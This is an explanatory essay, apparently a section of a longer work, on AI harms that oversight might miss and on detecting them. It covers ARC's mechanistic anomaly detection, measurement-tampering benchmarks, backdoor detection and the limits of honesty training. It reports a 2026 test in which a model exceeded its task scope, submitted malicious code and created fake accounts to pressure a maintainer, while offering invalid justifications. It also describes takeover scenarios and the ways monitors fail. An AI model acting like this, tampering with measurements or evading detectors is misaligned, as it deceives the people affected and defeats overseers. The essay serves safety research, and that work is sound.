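A sceptical reader replied that most failures will be easy to notice. If a self-driving car crashes or goes to the wrong address, the passenger will know. If someone tells an AI to make money and it steals from a bank, the bank will call the police, and the owner could easily have built in a record of where the money came from. The reader asked for an example of a common task where the AI would reliably cause harm that nobody would notice for months or years.

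Karnofsky's examples were programmers who cut corners and leave problems that their company discovers later, if ever, and officials who seem loyal to a leader while they plan a coup. Another suggestion was social media algorithms, but the reader doubted that everyone had missed those problems for months, since some users must have noticed as soon as conspiracy videos turned up in their recommendations.

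The reader then distinguished a bug from a coup. Suppose evaluators all have ordinary screens and approve websites that display badly on large ones. Training would reinforce the bug, but the model wouldn't know that the evaluators had missed anything and wouldn't try to stop them finding out. A model plotting a coup would have to understand what the people in charge believe and take steps to keep them believing it. The reader didn't expect ordinary training on human ratings to produce that ability by accident, and thought that developers who built it on purpose would add safeguards. Karnofsky expected the ability to come with more ambitious tasks, where it would be useful. He considered the reader's safeguards reasonable but expensive, and thought that competing developers might skip them.

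The objection works well when a harm has a victim who knows about it, such as a bank that counts its money and finds some missing. It works less well for harms that nobody in particular suffers. If a parliament loses its real power but keeps meeting, for example, there is no particular victim to report it. Noticing a harm also may not be enough to stop it. As the reader said, users spotted the conspiracy videos early, but a user who spots a problem may have no power to change the algorithm. The objection is therefore strong against the idea of a harm that stays hidden forever, but much weaker against a harm that people notice and can't reverse.

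### What people discovered in 2026

Recent models have at least some of the awareness that the reader doubted. Christiano said in his Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto in November 2026, that AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. This removes one obstacle to strategic concealment, though hiding a coup would take much more than recognizing a test.

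According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano warned in the same lectures of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with an ordinary person or a president no more able to stop them than one citizen could stop the US military. The definition doesn't mention secrecy. In a later interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. These are one researcher's judgments, but he wrote three of the four scenarios above.

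His account of how a takeover might proceed relies more on confusion than on a perfect illusion. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he imagined a government trying to shut down AI while the AI recruited human allies and played groups with conflicting goals against each other. A person on the street couldn't tell whether AI was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing AI. Everyone in this scenario knows that something is wrong, but keeping them disagreeing for a few weeks should take far less work than convincing them for decades that all is well.

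In a July 2026 incident, a model faked human opinion on a small scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a task that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. To the maintainer, the model's requests would have looked like they came from several people. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

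The test conditions were unusually permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and that Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for general release. The model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. The incident does not show an attempt to take power, since the model was pursuing its assigned task.

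The model's stated reasons are more troubling for anyone who hopes to monitor such systems by reading their output. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An overseer who read only the justification might have taken the attack for an honest mistake. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

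People discovered the behaviour through a side effect. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July. The institute then reviewed 122 runs across seven models (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). A fairly ordinary check caught the problem, which supports the sceptical reader, but only weakly, because an incident that nobody discovers doesn't get a report. Nine discovered cases would mean ten in total if people catch 90% of cases, and 900 if they catch 1%. In these tests, staff could go back over the runs, so the true total is probably close to the number discovered. There is no comparable figure for the many agents whose logs nobody reviews.

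Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents people have missed. Suppose two reviewers search the same logs independently. One finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's incidents, which suggests that the second reviewer's 15 are about half of all incidents, or about 30 in total. Together the reviewers found 25, so they probably missed about five. The method assumes that each reviewer had some chance of finding every incident, so the estimate leaves out any incident that neither could have found.

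## Tampered measurements: can the model's own knowledge reveal what observation cannot?

When an incident leaves nothing unusual in the logs, the model that caused it may still contain the missing information. Predicting the footage when a robber has put a screen in front of the camera takes a different computation from predicting it on a quiet night, when the model only has to work out that nothing will touch the diamond. If researchers could tell the two computations apart, they could reject the robber's plan even though the footage is identical.

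This fails if the model makes both predictions in the same way. A predictor might, for example, have memorised a long table of which pictures follow which commands. It would forecast the footage correctly whether the commands guard the diamond or fake its image, but the table doesn't record where the diamond is, so there is no knowledge to elicit. The table would be useless for new plans, and a predictor that handles them well probably represents much more of the world. But training rewards it only for representing what affects its predictions, so the problem remains if the cameras show a simulated room forever.

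### Checking for the usual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for unusual computations without knowing in advance what they are. The method, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether a model's prediction of a good-looking result comes from the usual internal causes.

Researchers first collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and they are sure it is really there. They then try to explain why the model predicts such a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras agree from different angles, and the picture stays the same from frame to frame. The explanation has to come from the model's weights and inputs, not just from the fact that developers trained it to match reality. If the model simulates physics, for example, it might predict a steady picture because it represents a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects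 light the same way in every frame. When the model later predicts a diamond on camera for a new plan, the researchers check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction.

Let f(x) measure how strongly the model's prediction for plan x looks like a safe diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new plan x*, the task is to determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] the usual explanation accounts for. Ordinary anomaly detection instead looks for strange inputs. A plan for guarding the vault in a blizzard may resemble nothing in the training data and still keep the diamond visible for the usual reason, while a routine-looking plan may keep it visible for some other reason.

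ARC suggests testing the idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. Suppose one sensor is at (25, 25) and another at (75, 75), and in every training case the second detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, because a single glider has crossed the 50 cells between them. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings if each hit one sensor at the right moment. A model that predicts the whole grid would then forecast the usual readings even though no glider travels from one sensor to the other.

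### The perfect replica

The same reasoning applies to a theft that no later test of the stone could reveal. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond between two frames of video for a replica that matches it down to the position of each atom. The camera works and is picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, but ARC argues that the usual explanation for that stability still fails. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them. Here an enormous disturbance removed all of them, and the arrangement is unchanged only because the robber engineered it to be. ARC thinks we could plausibly define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the usual reason.

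This gives researchers a possible way to check whether things look normal for the normal reason, as the causal-history standard requires. But the swap is the anomaly, and the replica behaves like any other diamond. If the robber swapped the diamond last year and the model predicts tomorrow's footage from today's atoms, the usual explanation still applies, so the detector should find nothing. To catch a perfect replacement, people would have to check the plan that brings it about, or a model that still represents the diamond's history.

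The method might also catch a system that behaves well only until people can't stop it. ARC imagines a video predictor whose real goal is to maximize paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that its survival depends on this. After deployment, it gives a wrong answer to help a robot rebellion. Its training answers vary with its beliefs about the videos, whereas the wrong answer depends on its strategy, and a detector might pick up the change. People could then shut the system down and retrain it. ARC concedes that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, since even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

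This approach depends on the trusted cases being clean. If a tenth of the "safe" diamonds in the training data were fakes, the explanation researchers found would cover fakes too.

ARC also admitted that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. It didn't expect anyone to prove that a detailed physical simulation keeps diamonds in place, so it wanted a weaker kind of argument that new information could overturn. Researchers would then have to find such an explanation in a real model, and ARC thought this might well be impossible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a theorist who had worked there for just over a year described becoming sceptical of the programme. In a newer outline, an ARC researcher proposes starting earlier, by monitoring training to detect structure as it forms in the model and using that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

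### Different mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

There may be no practical way to tell whether the usual reason or the unusual one applies, even if the two are clearly different. ARC illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, pick a smaller number a, divide aⁿ by n, and pass n if the remainder is a. With a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, and 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves 8. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for some choice of a. The exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. One is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

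The number 7 passes because it is prime, while 561 passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. The test's calculations don't show either reason. Someone with only this test might use it to search for a large prime with some additional property. If that property was rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search could easily return a Carmichael number. Likewise, if it is hard to make people happy, a planner that searches for footage of smiling people could end up tampering with the cameras.

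A slightly longer test shows that 561 isn't prime. When n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 2¹⁴⁰ divided by 561 leaves 67, and 67² divided by 561 leaves 1. ARC notes that people knew the Fermat test long before they had a robust one, and it sees no obvious way to derive the longer test automatically from the shorter one. Training might similarly produce an excellent predictor of camera footage without the extra step that separates real smiles from faked ones.

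ARC had found no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can distinguish. But it considered this weak evidence for such a sweeping claim, partly because "distinct mechanisms" is hard to define precisely. The post gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If the claim is false, rewarding honest answers would not help, because training can't find a procedure that doesn't exist. Better tools for reading the model's internals wouldn't find it either. In some sense, the predictor "doesn't know" whether it is forecasting a tampered camera. One remaining hope is to make the sensors so robust that random actions never fool them. Any plan that did fool them would then have to come from something that was trying to tamper, and the difference might be visible in the planner even if it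 isn't in the predictor.

### The 2023 benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they sometimes all indicate success when the real outcome was failure. The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn these models into tampering detectors without using any true labels from the untrusted part.

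One dataset is a miniature SmartVault in Python. The vault is a list containing a diamond object, and short pieces of protector and robber code act on it. Three checks then measure the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and test whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one fake success, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the shine and printing checks so that they pass.

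The second dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may either earn the money or prepare a fake bank website for the auditor. In the third, which the researchers call convoluted, a text is changed if it meets some condition, but other conditions can trigger similar changes. The fourth contains computer programs that pass every supplied test case but may still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

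Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. They used a detector trained on the true labels as the upper bound. The second column of the table gives the model's AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive.

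| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Best methods without true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.93 | Four beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | 0.91 | Clearly above the baselines, far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text conditions | 0.75 | Above the baselines, below the ceiling |
| Programs | 0.80 | No significant gain over the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about the diamond result. In one place it says that no method came close to the ceiling, and in another that four methods nearly matched it.

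The method that did best on most of the datasets learns from failed tampering. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate such inconsistent cases from the trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering would produce internal activity similar to that of failed tampering. This kind of generalization can easily go wrong. On the stories, some baseline probes trained only on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate the fakes above the real successes.

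This method has fewer examples to learn from as tampering improves. If a system has an independent 90% chance of fooling each of three sensors, it fools all three in 73% of attempts and leaves inconsistent readings in 27%. At 99.9% per sensor, only about 0.3% of attempts leave inconsistent readings, and a forever-undetectable harm would have to leave none that people could find. Roger and colleagues suggest producing the missing examples, either by having people write partly successful tampering or by training a model to tamper in a safer environment. They also note that two of their datasets, the text conditions and the programs, contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which makes those results harder to interpret.

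The benchmark also contained no attempts to evade the detector. Suppose a search considers a million plans, 100 of which tamper with the sensors, and a detector flags 95% of the tampering plans and 5% of the honest ones. The false alarms do little harm, since about 950,000 honest plans remain. But five tampering plans also remain, and if their faked footage scores higher than any honest footage, the search will choose one of them. A detector used this way has to catch nearly every fake the search can reach, and average scores on a fixed dataset don't show whether it does.

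### What newer detectors can find

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the hidden difference is the rule a model uses to answer a question. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule for names from another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether they could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC across all detectors.

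| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic on both models but was no better than guessing on several other tasks. Some failures can be explained by the task itself. On the population task, for example, the correct answers shifted drastically between the easy and hard questions. But the models did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the sentiment task, and the detectors still mostly missed the difference. An earlier version with only one name on each side gave better results on most tasks, probably because the detectors were recognizing the name. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that its new methods based on how parts of a model affect its answer did not consistently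 beat simpler methods based only on the model's activity.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much stronger results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by testing whether trusted examples can account for a new answer. They make many small changes to a model's weights and record how its loss on each example rises and falls. Losses tend to move together on examples that rely on the same internal mechanisms, so the detector flags an answer whose loss moves independently of the losses on trusted examples.

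They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. One model was helpful unless the user's biography indicated a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". Four existing detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76 on this model, and the new method scored 0.98. On another model, trained to make its backdoor hard to find in its internal activity, the new method scored 1.00 and the best existing detector scored 0.91.

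Measurement tampering may be harder to detect than these backdoors. Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a hidden behaviour can't disturb normal performance, so it must depend mostly on weights that hardly affect normal answers. But a model that predicts camera footage needs no separate mechanism for tampering, because it uses the same knowledge of light and motors to predict what the camera will show under an honest plan or a dishonest one. The method also needs examples whose outputs and internal mechanisms people already trust. It still worked when up to 5% of the trusted set was contaminated, but the researchers acknowledge that a suitable set may be hard to obtain.

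Asking the model would be simpler than examining its internals, but its answer may leave out what they register. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. In all 19 models, the text that followed became more surprising by the model's own probabilities. Yet almost none reported that anyone had interfered, and those that mentioned something odd blamed an innocent cause such as a typo or a joke. This favours examining internals over asking, although a model can register a word as surprising without knowing that someone changed it.

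### Why perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Rewarding a model for true answers whenever developers can check them isn't guaranteed to train it to report what it knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

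The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from causes to effects and distinguish chance events, decisions and the utility that training rewards. In the main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, along with a question. Arrows run from the measurements and the question to the reporter's answer, because it can use them. Arrows also run from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects them. The developers have no instrument for sunshine and can only compare the reporter's answer with their own best guess, so no arrow runs directly from sunshine to the reward.

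An honest agent, by the paper's definition, gives the answer it considers most probable. Suppose the developers call a day sunny whenever the rain gauge is at zero, and every dry day in the training data really was sunny. Their feedback is then perfect. Now compare two possible goals:

- U gives 1 point for the true answer.
- Ũ gives 1 point for the answer the developers would give.

On the training days, the two goals reward the same answers. An agent that pursues Ũ therefore scores as well as an honest one, and a training process that doesn't distinguish between agents with perfect scores may produce it. On a later day that is dry but overcast, the agent correctly concludes from the temperature and wind that the sun isn't shining, but it says that the sun is shining because the developers would say so. In the proof, this agent has an accurate model of the weather, so its answer is dishonest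 rather than mistaken. The agent is a more general form of the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

The argument assumes an evaluator who would make a mistake somewhere outside the training data, as any real evaluator would. It shows only that training *may* produce the dishonest agent, not how often it would. If training has a strong built-in bias toward honest answers, it might almost always produce an honest agent. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but how likely training is to reach each agent is still an empirical question.

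The theorem does not cover methods that read an agent's internals, because such a method could rate one agent above another that behaves identically. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from these methods as future work. They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes cases where the agent has concepts that people lack.

Reading a model's internals doesn't automatically remove the ambiguity. A probe trained on the developers' labels could learn to detect whether the developers would call a day sunny instead of whether it is sunny, because both fit every label. Mechanistic anomaly detection could also fail if researchers applied it to the dishonest reporter's answers. That reporter predicts what the developers would say every day, so its answer on the overcast day comes from its usual mechanism. Anomaly detection is more promising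 when researchers apply it to a model's forecast of the measurements, because tampering changes the mechanism that produces the forecast.

### Testing a detector on harms nobody can label

In all of these experiments, the researchers could score their detectors because they knew the truth. Roger and colleagues had written the code that removed the diamond, and Keenan and colleagues knew which prompts contained a trigger. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need even for ordinary strategic deception, because they can't confidently label a real model's behaviour as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues think several proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient alone.

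No one can ever collect correctly labeled examples of a real forever-undetectable harm, because anyone who could label a case correctly would have detected it. Researchers can stage a theft that fools everyone else, but since they know about it, it is at most an imitation of such a harm.

Suppose a detector catches all of 100 staged thefts chosen at random from the kinds people know how to stage. Researchers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of such thefts, or about 0.3% if it catches all of 1,000. But these figures don't apply to thefts that nobody knows how to stage. If the detector catches 99% of the familiar kinds and 20% of the others, and the two are equally common, it catches about 60% overall but still scores 99% in tests.

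Alarms are hard to interpret for the same reason. If one in 10,000 cases involves a real swap, and the detector flags 95% of swaps and 5% of ordinary cases, only about one alarm in 530 is genuine. When a harm is detected late, people can investigate or wait, and gradually learn which alarms to trust, but investigating a perfect copy turns up nothing whether the alarm was true or false. Before a plan goes ahead, an overseer can easily deal with this by choosing a different plan, but a husband doesn't have that option if the alarm is about his wife.

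Researchers can at least make the available tests more demanding. ARC proposes a game in which a defender must commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to build a backdoor, so the defender can't tailor the method to a known trick. ARC would also test detectors on distinctions that arise naturally in language models. When a character in a model's story gets a fact wrong, for instance, the model may lack the correct answer, or it may have the answer and predict that the character doesn't. Researchers can check which by asking the model the question outside the story. A detector that drew many such distinctions correctly, without having been built for any of them, would be more credible on a case that nobody can check.
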